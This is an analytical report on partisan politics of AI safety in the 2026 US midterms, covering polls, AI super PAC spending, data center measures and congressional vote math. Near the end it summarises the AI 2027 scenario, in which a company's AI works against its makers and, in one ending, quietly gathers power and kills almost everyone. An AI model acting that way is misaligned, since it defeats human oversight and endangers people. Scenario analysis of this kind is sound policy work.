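To measure the effect of the warnings and Trump's reply, a pollster would need to ask Republicans and Democrats the same question shortly before and shortly after. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Three pollsters repeated questions over longer periods, but none of the results gives a breakdown by party at both dates:

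| Answer | Group | Before | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | All adults | 55% (March 2026) | 53% |
| Government needs to regulate AI (Rasmussen Reports) | Likely voters | 61% (March 2026) | 64% |
| Concerned that AI could end humanity (YouGov) | Liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% |
| Concerned that AI could end humanity (YouGov) | Conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% |

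The changes in the first two rows are within the margins of error. The Quinnipiac question was about harm in daily life rather than AI safety, so it could easily have missed a rise in fear of catastrophe. Still, the result rules out a general collapse in AI's reputation in September. The big fall came earlier, when the share expecting more harm than good from AI rose 11 points in the year to March (Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026)).

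The last two rows, from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, are the best evidence that Americans now divide politically over the danger itself. When YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about AI ending the human race, conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals. Three and a half years later, liberals were 17 points more worried than conservatives, entirely because liberals' concern had risen. Much the same had happened with climate change.

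These groups are based on ideology, though, and many Democrats call themselves moderate, so the gap between the parties is probably smaller than 17 points. Part of that gap also existed before the warnings. In a YouGov survey in March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race.

Polls on the speed of AI development come closest to a before-and-after comparison by party. YouGov found that 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly at the start of June. By late July, 56% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats thought so. AP-NORC's figures in late September were 54% for Republicans and 76% for Democrats. The Republican drop therefore came before Trump's "hoax" remarks. From July to September, the Republican share fell by 2 points and the Democratic share rose by 8, widening the gap from 12 points to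 22. But the pollsters and wording differed, and the margin of error on a change like that is about 10 points.

If Republican opinion didn't change, Republicans may have ignored both the warnings and Trump's dismissal of them, or the two may have cancelled out. The warnings should have made people more worried, and Trump's dismissal should have made his supporters less worried. Democrats heard only alarm from their leaders, which could explain why they became more worried. Gallup's polling gives one reason to think Republicans weren't simply following the president. Before the warnings, they were still the most trusting political group on AI, but their trust had fallen from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest decline of any group.

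The clearest change was that more people treated AI as a priority. The share choosing it as one of five priorities in Navigator's polls nearly doubled between August and early October. Fear alone hadn't had that effect before. In Jain's poll, only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI among their top two issues, so people who thought AI would probably end humanity were hardly more likely than anyone else to treat it as a priority. The September warnings seem to have made more people care about AI, which many of them already feared, just as party leaders were starting to tell them which side to take.

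## Do factions, campaign money and elections push AI safety toward one party?

Politicians and donors in both parties disagree among themselves about AI, and the two main AI campaign networks each support candidates from both parties. But groups that favor the industry spent more on Republicans, and groups that criticize it attacked Republicans almost exclusively. Democrats then won Congress after campaigning against data centers, though a national swing against Trump's party could explain nearly all of the results. There is little sign that AI safety itself changed many votes.

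### Four factions

In May 2026 the political scientist Kyle Saunders drew a map of the factions fighting over AI policy. He divided each party into critics and supporters of AI:

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Critics of AI | **Anti-industry:** Elizabeth Warren, Bernie Sanders, Lina Khan, large unions | **Populist:** Josh Hawley, Steve Bannon, Marsha Blackburn, Tucker Carlson |
| Supporters of AI | **Pro-technology:** Gavin Newsom, Ritchie Torres, Alex Bores, the investor Reid Hoffman | **Pro-industry:** J.D. Vance, David Sacks, Elon Musk, the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel |

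The anti-industry Democrats have two complaints. Khan, who ran the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, objects to the power of a few large companies, while Sanders and the unions worry more about lost jobs. The pro-technology Democrats are a minority among their party's policy experts. The pro-industry Republicans disagree with one another too, but Saunders thinks shared donors and direct access to the White House have kept their policies fairly coherent.

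Critics in both parties, such as Khan and Hawley, attack concentrated corporate power, surveillance and the replacement of workers. But Khan went to court to stop mergers, while Hawley has focused on banning TikTok and changing Section 230, the law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Saunders attributes the difference to their cultural and ideological starting points. People who trust federal regulators will tend to want a stronger agency, while those who don't may prefer to let people sue.

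Those examples concern technology companies in general. On AI safety, the two wings have come closer to agreeing on a remedy. Hawley wrote his testing bill with a Democrat, and in September Bannon joined Sanders in calling for a slower AI race. But no Republican has sponsored Sanders's ban on superintelligence.

The map also doesn't show whether people want the government to test the most dangerous AI systems, which even people who like AI can support. Saunders lists Bores among AI's supporters, but Bores co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and the industry's biggest campaign network spent millions of dollars to keep him out of Congress. Newsom signed California's safety law, and Musk backed Anthropic's call to slow down. A map of AI safety would need a third dimension for support for testing, on which Bores is probably closer to Hawley than to Andreessen.

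Saunders warns that his map describes politicians, donors and policy experts, and that voters may divide differently. *Newsweek* checked the politicians more systematically by scoring every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, reported that the results were mostly mixed across party lines, as the map would predict. The exception was data centers, on which Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, so at least one AI issue had begun to divide politicians by party before the election.

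### What the two networks want

Most AI campaign money goes through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the biggest donors. One of the network's founders told reporters that the national rules should include "strong and smart guardrails" (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026).

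Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. WYSU (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit that opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws without adequate federal protections. Anthropic's Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, the company has given the nonprofit millions on the condition that it not spend the money on elections, although such a gift can still free up other money for campaigns.

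Both networks have one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats, which suggests their donors don't expect AI to become one party's issue. They are copying Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to reward allies and punish opponents in both parties.

### Which party got the money

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats during the 2026 campaign, most of it before November (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Sledge found that the two AI super PAC networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

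Rouhandeh reported that pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans (about 63% of the total) and $11 million on Democrats. Skeptical groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. These totals seem to leave out the Bores race, because Rouhandeh names only Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, and Carlos De La Cruz, a Texas Republican, as candidates who received more than $1 million in support from skeptical groups.

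Donors look like they are starting to divide by party, but Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress while the groups were spending, and an industry that wants favours from Congress will usually support whichever party runs it. If Leading the Future moves its money toward Democrats over the next two years, the Republican tilt of 2026 mostly reflected who held power. If it keeps supporting Republicans while they are in the minority, the division among donors will be more lasting.

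The most expensive fight was among Democrats, in the June primary for New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, by Stan's figures. Bores finished second. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and he pledged to pursue Bores's AI agenda (Fortune (2026)). The industry therefore defeated Bores without getting a nominee who opposed his position on AI. In that district, at least, Democratic voters had no leading candidate who opposed AI safety rules, which is what we would expect if Democrats were coming to agree on the issue. But a Manhattan primary is a poor guide to Democrats elsewhere.

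Among Republicans, Doug Fiefia won election to the Utah state Senate after months of publicly defying the White House, which had blocked his AI transparency bill, according to Axios. The president's opposition evidently did not end Fiefia's political career.

### Safe seats and close races

On November 3, Democrats flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts (Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). The next morning Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks technology companies' political spending, reported that the side backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called (White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). She counts a race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or leaning toward one party. A thirteenth race, in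 Michigan's 4th District, later went against the crypto groups too.

Crypto groups spent most of the money on the losing side of those first nine defeats. The two industries spent $74.7 million in total, and $64 million of that was crypto money spent on one race, for the Senate in Ohio. Three of the nine defeats involved no AI money. By November 13, crypto groups had lost seven general election contests in which they backed an underdog or spent on a close race, and had won one, the Senate race in Nebraska (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

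AI groups' record is easier to judge separately. Among the twelve races, leaving out those where AI groups spent money only in the primary, seven remain:

| Race | AI group and amount | What the money was for | Result for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, about $4.1 million | Supporting Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, about $1 million | Supporting Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
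| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | Supporting Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 | Supporting Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $81,000 | Supporting Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 | Opposing Laurie Buckhout (R) | Won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 | Opposing Gabe Evans (R) | Won |

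The Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, used a Kansas advertisement to promote AI and warn that left-wing Democrats would regulate it for their own benefit. The Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules.

Every group that supported a Republican lost, and both groups that opposed one won. The two winning groups want more AI regulation, but their wins aren't clear evidence of support for it, because a group that picked candidates for their views on farming would have had the same record if it had picked the same parties. Stan cites a *Fortune* tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost, including those the pro-safety side supported. Rogers, for example, had called for slowing AI down and lost.

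The groups themselves describe the results differently. A Fairshake spokesman said the crypto network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. Most of those wins were expected. By White's breakdown, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive, primaries included. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", even though Republicans on its own side lost. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Such spending can earn a winner's gratitude, but it isn't evidence of what voters think. Even OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

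These races are a weak test of opinion on AI because a voter could easily have seen the ads without knowing that AI was involved. In the Illinois primaries in March, ads from crypto and AI groups only occasionally alluded to their industries and mostly promised to fight Trump, according to Fortune (2026).

### Data centers on the ballot

On November 3, voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and the side opposing development won 40 of them, according to Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticized data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The opposing side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said Democrats and Republicans did not differ much in the areas that voted for restrictions.

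Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* found that support for building data centers across the country fell from 65% of voters in March 2025 to about 36% in April 2026, while opposition rose from 14% to 53%. Candidates of both parties responded with advertisements against data centers (Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026)).

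Voters' views on data centers still differ by party. In a July poll, 53% of Harris voters and 33% of Trump voters opposed a data center within three miles of their home, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. Opposition had grown faster among Democrats. By November, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found from exit polls that most Republicans also opposed one in their area. The party gap among voters therefore seems much smaller than the gap in Congress, and Republican politicians who defend data centers disagree with many of their own supporters.

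Democrats used the issue much more. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democratic ads attacked technology companies, with total spending of about $60 million by some estimates. It found only two such ads from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight, which advocates tougher rules on these companies, argues that so many campaigns would not have paid for the message unless their own testing showed it worked. The number of campaigns that used the message is reasonable evidence that it helped Democrats, though campaigns also copy one another. Most of the ads connected the companies to living costs or to corruption in Washington, and a few warned about the dangers of AI.

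### Backlash or national swing?

Several accounts, including Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026), credit anger over data centers with helping Democrats win. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) pointed to Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers ended long Republican control of the governorships. The results also seem to count against a prediction by Dave Vorland of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that leans Democratic, that attacking technology companies loses Democrats votes. Saunders had named the midterms as the test of that prediction.

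But Democrats gained almost everywhere. *Election Night 2026* (2026), a memo from The Bench, which recruits Democratic candidates, listed 33 Democrats who had won or were leading in seats that Trump carried by at least 10 points. In Kansas, where AI groups spent only $81,000, the Democratic Senate candidate did 21 points better than the party had in 2024. Trump carried South Carolina by about 18 points that year, so a swing as large as the one in Kansas would have defeated Graham there even without the attacks on her as "Data Center Darline".

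Two governors offer a rough comparison. Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, had both welcomed data centers but turned against them before the election. Abbott even paused their construction in Texas, PBS News reported. He lost and Shapiro won. Because both candidates ended up opposing data centers, the results fit their parties better than their positions on the issue. But Abbott's opponent called his reversal an election ploy, and voters who agreed with her may not have given him credit for it.

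To separate the two explanations, a researcher could compare similar districts with and without a planned data center:

effect of the issue = average swing in districts with a project − average swing in similar districts without one

A national swing would raise both averages and cancel out in the comparison. The calculation needs many districts because local candidates and events also move votes. If the swing in otherwise similar districts has a standard deviation of 6 points, comparing 30 of each kind gives a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. A comparison of that size could detect a large backlash but could miss an effect of 1 or 2 points, which could still decide a close race. The researcher would also have to account for where companies build. If they prefer fast-growing suburbs, those areas might have swung toward Democrats for other reasons.

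Comparing Republicans with one another would also help. If the issue drove voters away, Republicans who defended data centers should have lost more ground than those in similar seats who opposed them early. Showing an ad about data centers in some randomly chosen neighbourhoods but not others would be an even better test. As of early December, nobody appears to have published results from any of these tests.

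The exit polls suggest the effect was limited. Most voters who opposed data centers chose Democrats, but some would have done so anyway, and Republicans who opposed data centers still voted overwhelmingly for their own party.

### Did AI safety move votes?

CBS News found that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters. Mills reported that Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. Buchanan's figure seems to come from people picking a single issue, so the two findings are compatible if data centers bothered a lot of people who voted mainly on something else.

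If everyone in Buchanan's 1% had switched from a Republican to a Democrat because of AI, the margin would have moved by 2 points. That could have changed the result in a few close races, but it is much smaller than a 21-point swing in Kansas. The effect could be larger, because a voter who named the cost of living as the main issue might have seen an ad blaming data centers for higher electricity bills.

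Neither figure isolates AI safety. Even electricity prices explain less of the opposition to data centers than campaigns assumed. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a poll in which expected effects on the community's quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor measured. Prices mattered about as much as pollution, jobs or growth. People in Buchanan's focus groups called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", a view someone could hold without having heard of frontier models.

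Fear of losing control of AI might have contributed to the mood. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said voters weren't angry about one specific thing AI was doing but felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control. That worry is much vaguer than the one Amodei raised in September. The most useful exit poll would have asked voters separately about data centers, electricity bills and humans losing control of AI, and also how they voted in 2024. If people who feared losing control but didn't object to data centers had moved toward Democrats more than other voters did, that would be good evidence that AI safety changed votes.

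Politicians may not wait for such evidence. Tech Oversight is already telling Democrats that a return to light regulation would betray their campaign promises, and members who believe that hostility to AI companies won them their seats have a reason to keep it up. Republicans could conclude that they need to defend their donors, or that accepting their help was a mistake. Voters in Buchanan's poll put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries Democrats should crack down on. But a crackdown on data centers would satisfy many of those voters without making any AI model safer.

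## Would AI safety fare worse if one party owned it?

AI safety would probably fare worse in Congress if it became one party's issue, at least until 2029. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but they can't pass an AI safety law without some Republican votes, and they would need many more if Trump vetoed it. But support in both parties hasn't produced a federal law either. People who want stronger safeguards therefore disagree about whether to avoid partisanship, act before it sets in, or use it.

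### Keeping AI safety out of party politics

Many of the people who most fear partisanship come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that steered a lot of talent and money into early AI safety research. One version of their argument starts from a theory by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. In this theory, while the public isn't watching, a small circle of agencies, committees and interest groups makes policy on an issue through minor technical changes. A disaster, a new moral framing or a social movement can then push the issue into open party conflict, where policy changes suddenly and for ideological reasons.

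Gun control is the main example. Politicians mostly treated it as a question of crime prevention until 1977, when the National Rifle Association shifted its focus from hunting to the right to bear arms. Some states now let people carry guns without a permit, while others have passed "red-flag" laws that let courts take guns from people they judge dangerous. If AI safety became partisan in the same way, a party opposed to it could undo existing rules, and it could block new ones for as long as it held the presidency or 41 Senate seats.

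Even a party hostile to AI safety would probably accept a few safeguards, just as most opponents of gun control would keep guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders. The harm from partisanship therefore depends on how much regulation AI needs. A hostile party might leave enough in place if AI needs only disclosure and some testing, but almost certainly not if the world needs licensing or a treaty.

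Congress can sometimes act despite party conflict, as it has on guns. In June 2022, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, 15 Republican senators and 14 Republican representatives helped pass a gun safety law. But the law was modest, and it was the first major one in almost 30 years. A delay that long would be much worse for AI.

The proposed remedies draw on issues that mostly stayed out of party politics, such as aviation safety and the ozone layer. Under these proposals, advocates would use plain language, present the danger as a technical problem, recruit allies from both parties and stay neutral toward the AI ethics movement, which works on problems such as biased models and has a left-wing reputation. Other remedies would give both parties the same facts to argue from. These include standard tests of AI models, annual bipartisan briefings, forums where experts work out rules before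 politicians take sides, and a confidential database of laboratories' safety incidents, modelled on the one American pilots use.

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* also asks advocates to keep quiet about unrelated subjects. If an astronomer warned of an approaching asteroid but kept posting about zoning, people would doubt the warning. The essay blames the polarization of climate change partly on industries that spent decades presenting concern about it as a left-wing hobby, and partly on activists who helped them by taking up other causes too. It says safety organisations should take no position on other issues and should cultivate champions in both parties.

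The best reply is that advocates don't control the most powerful cues. Trump called the danger a hoax, and it isn't clear that any bipartisan briefing would have stopped him. Neutrality probably still helps somewhat, because it lets a Republican such as Thune back a testing bill without appearing to side with Democrats.

### Passing laws before voters notice

Others think AI safety will become partisan whatever advocates do, so they want Congress to pass the important laws quietly before that happens. They draw on the theory of "Secret Congress", which the political newsletter Slow Boring set out in 2021. Voting for a famous bill can give a president of the other party a success, which is risky for a member whose primary voters are paying attention. An obscure bill carries little of that risk. In late 2020, for instance, Congress put $35 billion into clean energy research and cut the use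 of a potent greenhouse gas, in a measure its supporters did not present as a climate bill.

Slow Boring also cites the political scientist Frances Lee, who argues that the parties move further apart on an issue when the president champions it. Even Trump's support for a testing law in 2027 might therefore make some Democrats less willing to back it.

Anton Leicht applies similar reasoning to AI in *Seductive Salience*. He argues that once an AI issue becomes prominent, its politics depend more on the economy and the public mood than on a policy's merits. That may be acceptable for help to displaced workers, which won't pass without public pressure anyway. But he thinks rules for frontier models need precision, because a clumsy rule might push companies to use their best models only internally, where the public has less influence over them. Leicht admits that delaying the public's say is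 uncomfortable in a democracy, but he thinks elected officials should get a chance to act first, and voters can then judge the results.

Congress might still be able to pass AI safety rules quietly, even though a fifth of Americans already put AI among their top five issues. Climate change was also a well-known issue in 2020, when Congress passed a climate measure with little publicity, and few voters will read the audit rules in a defence bill.

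A more serious objection is that obscurity helps whoever has the best lobbyists. "Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones," according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. This view has some academic support. In *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, an interview with Grossmann (2026), Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee described how corporate scandals can rouse the public enough to overcome the power of big business.

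The proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws weakens the case for quiet lawmaking. The House passed it inside a huge package, and the Senate removed it only after loud public opposition. Here, public attention protected the states' power to pass safety laws.

Leicht accepts that noisy campaigns are good at blocking policies, but he complains that the coalition that stopped the moratorium can't agree on what to pass instead. *The Flood* describes Americans for Responsible Innovation's campaign against Lori Trahan's bipartisan draft. The campaign's ads ignored the draft's safety rules and attacked its preemption of state laws, and one closed with images of a vigil for dead children. Unions and child-safety groups have little reason to trade away state laws for audits of frontier models, so an alliance with them makes such a deal harder.

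It is also unclear whether obscurity causes agreement. Brown Political Review's *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship* suggests that some bills may be popular enough to pass whether or not anyone is watching. Agreement could also cause obscurity, because an uncontroversial bill gives reporters no fight to cover. The 2021 infrastructure law got heavy coverage and still passed the Senate with votes from both parties. To settle the question, a researcher would need cases where attention rose for reasons unrelated to the bill.

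An experiment can create that kind of attention, at least among voters. When Battiston and colleagues showed people political statements, they became less likely to take political action, and support for the most extreme petitions fell. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to build a mass movement. It also suggests that political attention doesn't automatically divide voters, though messages from rival party leaders might.

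### Letting one party fight for it

A broad consensus can also be useless if nobody will fight for it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that years of closed-door work made people distrust AI safety advocates and left a vacuum that industry lobbyists and populists filled. A protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that the cause can't match the industry's money and influence unless it joins forces with other groups, such as those worried about jobs, children or data centers.

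That coalition could include both parties, but some advocates would go further and ally with the left. A party that owned AI safety would give it committee time, staff and a place in campaigns. Something like this has happened in the states, where only Democratic governments have enacted laws on catastrophic risk.

People who take this view also think polarization did less damage to climate policy than its critics claim. Most other countries kept climate policy out of party conflict, and clean energy became cheap enough to spread without much help from Congress. When Congress did act, Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest climate law in American history, without any Republican votes.

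But Republicans cut short many of that law's tax credits in 2025, in the same package that had earlier included the AI moratorium. The wind farms that companies built in the meantime are still standing. A safety law repealed after three years would leave no comparable lasting benefit, because later models would probably be more dangerous than the ones it had covered.

The other parts of the climate comparison don't fit AI well either. Solar panels sell because they are cheap, but safety testing takes time that a company's rivals may not spend. If making AI safe turned out to take little time or money, partisanship would matter much less. Agreement in other countries would also help less than it did with climate, because so many of the leading AI companies are American.

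A party may also adopt the wrong version of the cause. Leicht thinks that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez took up AI safety because it suited their case against corporations, and that even the would-be supporters of their proposal defend it mainly as a message. He told Transformer that a movement that takes on every issue could end up dropping existential risk. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that advocates who stay out of politics will have no influence over what it passes. That seems a good reason to lobby and build a coalition, but it doesn't show that the coalition should belong to one party.

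### How rarely one party wins alone

Frances Lee and James Curry identified 254 policy priorities that majority parties in Congress announced between 1985 and 2016. The majority party got most of what it wanted over the other party's opposition on only ten of them, or 4%, according to the University of Maryland. Nine of those ten became law while one party held both Congress and the presidency.

Most laws that pass have support from both parties. *The Continuing Necessity for Bipartisanship*, from the Miller Center, reports that majorities of both parties voted for more than 80% of the laws enacted since 2012. Among the most important laws, 64% had the support of most of the minority party, and 90% had the support of at least a tenth of it.

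These figures show that a one-party bill is unlikely to become law, but not that a bipartisan bill is likely to. They cover only bills that became law, and a bill usually needs votes from both parties to do so. The fate of the AI bills of 2026 suggests that bipartisan bills often fail.

The Miller Center also found that different parties have controlled Congress and the presidency about three-quarters of the time since 1980. If the parties split the remaining quarter equally, a party that owned AI safety would control both branches about one year in eight, and even then it would usually have to overcome a filibuster.

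### What the 2027 Congress could pass

By December 4, Democrats had won 260 House seats and Republicans 173, as Commander (2026) reported in *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*. Two Louisiana seats will go to runoffs on December 12. The Senate will have 56 Democrats, including two independents who sit with them, and 44 Republicans. If every member votes and the Democrats stay united, these are the Republican votes they need:

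| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed | Share of Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm or reject a nominee | 51 senators | 56 | 0 | 0% |
| End a filibuster | 60 senators | 56 | 4 | 9% |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 representatives | 260 | 30 | 17% |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 senators | 56 | 11 | 25% |
| Approve a treaty | 67 senators | 56 | 11 | 25% |

Democratic wins in Louisiana could reduce the 30 to 28. Democratic defections would raise all of these numbers. If five Democratic senators voted no, an override would need votes from 16 Republican senators, more than a third of them.

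A treaty needs the same two-thirds vote in the Senate as a veto override, but only the president can submit one, and he can still refuse to ratify it after the Senate approves. Eleven Republican votes would therefore matter only if Trump wanted the treaty, in which case they would probably be easy to find. A later Democratic president would have more trouble getting Republican votes. Neither party has held 67 Senate seats since the 1960s, so a treaty that only one party supported would almost certainly fail.

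If Republicans vote against a safety bill as a bloc, it gets 56 votes in the Senate and dies by filibuster, so Trump never has to veto it. The picture changes quickly if they split as their voters do, but it depends on which poll answer their votes follow:

| Republicans in Congress vote yes in the same proportion as Republican voters who... | Share | Senate total | House total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
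| (all vote no) | 0% | 56 | 260 | Filibuster succeeds |
| disapprove of Trump's AI policy | 18% | 64 | 291 | Passes, but the Senate can't override a veto |
| think his administration takes AI's risks too lightly | 33% | 71 | 317 | Survives a veto |
| support mandatory testing before release | 72% | 88 | 385 | Survives a veto easily |

The 72% comes from a question that didn't mention Trump. The lower shares measure willingness to criticise him, which is closer to what an override vote would require. In polls between September and October, that willingness ranged from 18% to 33% depending on the question, a range that includes the Senate threshold of 25%.

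But members of Congress face similar pressures and tend to vote together, so a lopsided result is more likely than the table suggests. If 72% of Republicans in every state wanted testing and every Republican senator followed that majority, all 44 would vote yes, rather than 72% of them. If every Republican senator feared a primary challenger backed by Trump, none would.

In *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* (Stevenson 2026), the political scientist Sarah Binder says that few senators sit in the ideological center, so a bill that Democrats moved far enough to win four Republicans might attract a dozen or more. With 56 Democrats, a dozen Republicans would make 68 votes, one more than a veto override needs. Some of those Republicans might still back down if they had to vote directly against the president.

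The vote on the 2022 gun law is a rough guide to how Republicans vote on a partisan issue after a shock. About 30% of the party's senators and 7% of its representatives voted for it. The same shares in 2027 would be 13 Republican senators, enough to override a veto, but only 12 representatives, 18 too few. Biden supported the gun law, so those Republicans weren't defying a president of their own party.

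Republicans have occasionally done that too. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defence bill, partly because it didn't repeal legal protections for websites, and Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. He had only weeks left in office then, but in 2027 he will have two years left. Even so, adding AI testing to a bill that Congress has to pass is probably the best way to get it into law. An override would need votes from at least 41 Republicans across the two chambers, about three times the number who told MS NOW in September that they took AI's risks seriously.

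Democratic committee chairs can subpoena documents and hold hearings without any Republican votes. Casey Burgat, a former congressional researcher, told Stevenson that the new majority will have its earliest effect through investigations. Hearings could reveal what laboratories know about their own models, but they can't force anyone to test a model.

### Party conflict or indifference

Plenty of bills fail without any party fight, as the Kids Online Safety Act did when the House never voted on it. To become law, a bill needs somebody to bring it to a vote and enough members to support it:

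chance of a law = chance of a vote × chance of winning that vote

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an obscure testing bill has a 10% chance of reaching a vote and, if it does, a 60% chance of passing and surviving any veto. Its overall chance is 6%. If attention raised the first number to 50% and lowered the second to 40%, the overall chance would rise to 20%. If one party then adopted the bill as its own, the first number might rise to 90% and the second fall to 5%, for an overall chance of 4.5%. Someone who expects odds like these can reasonably want more attention for AI safety without wanting a party to own it.

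The two kinds of failure also need different remedies, because publicity can overcome indifference but may make party conflict worse. Before the midterms, a large part of the problem was indifference or something that looked like it. ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* quotes Leicht as saying that many policymakers in both parties were "still hiding" on AI until they could see how much voters cared. In *The Flood*, Leicht says that heavy campaign spending by AI groups had led congressional leaders to encourage members to take no position. Those members may have cared about AI and kept quiet out of caution, but the bills stalled either way.

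Democrats could neglect AI safety even with control of both chambers. ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026) describes a 100-day agenda centred on living costs, Medicaid, health insurance tax credits and investigations of Trump. Representative Tom Suozzi, a centrist from New York, wanted House Democrats to spend 75% of their time on affordability and 25% on accountability, which would leave no time for AI safety.

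The new Congress should make the two kinds of failure easier to tell apart. If a testing bill reaches the Senate floor and gets only 56 or 57 votes, party conflict will have blocked it. If it never gets out of a committee that Democrats run, the more likely causes are indifference and disagreement among Democrats.

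## How do AI scenarios differ between a polarized and a bipartisan United States?

Polarization would probably make a federal testing law less likely and an agreement with China harder to keep. But bipartisanship would help AI safety only if the parties agreed on restraint, and they might instead agree to race China. Most published AI scenarios barely mention the parties, so they offer limited guidance on this.

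### Scenarios without parties

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known detailed scenario, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over AI research. In October 2027 a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest system seems to be working against its makers. A committee of company and government officials then votes on whether to keep using it. In one ending they vote 6–4 to continue, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other they vote 6–4 to slow down, and humans stay in control.

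Congress has a small role in both endings. According to a note, Congress can't stop OpenBrain because it is "too slow, too divided" or too deferential to the president. The public dislikes OpenBrain long before the leak, with 25% approving of the company and 60% disapproving. After the leak, Congress issues subpoenas, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Many legislators, "especially those in the opposition party", now want above all to stop AI.

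That phrase is almost the only sign of party conflict in the scenario, and it doesn't identify the party. It implies that politicians turn against AI partly because their own party doesn't hold the White House. In the slowdown ending, every candidate is promising some combination of beating China and staying safe by the 2028 primaries.

In one ending, "immense public pressure" helps persuade the committee to slow down. In the race ending, most Americans support negotiating with China over a pause, but the president refuses. Politics becomes "less partisan" a month later, but by then a superhuman AI is already advising most senior officials and quietly gathering power.

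The same group's next scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027 that changes little, according to SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*. AI then dominates the 2028 presidential race, in which the candidates consider five plans:

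- **Plan A:** a slowdown that the United States and China can both verify
- **Plan B:** a US-led coalition against China
- **Plan C:** strong safety rules that use up some of America's lead
- **Plan D:** a race to superintelligence under light rules
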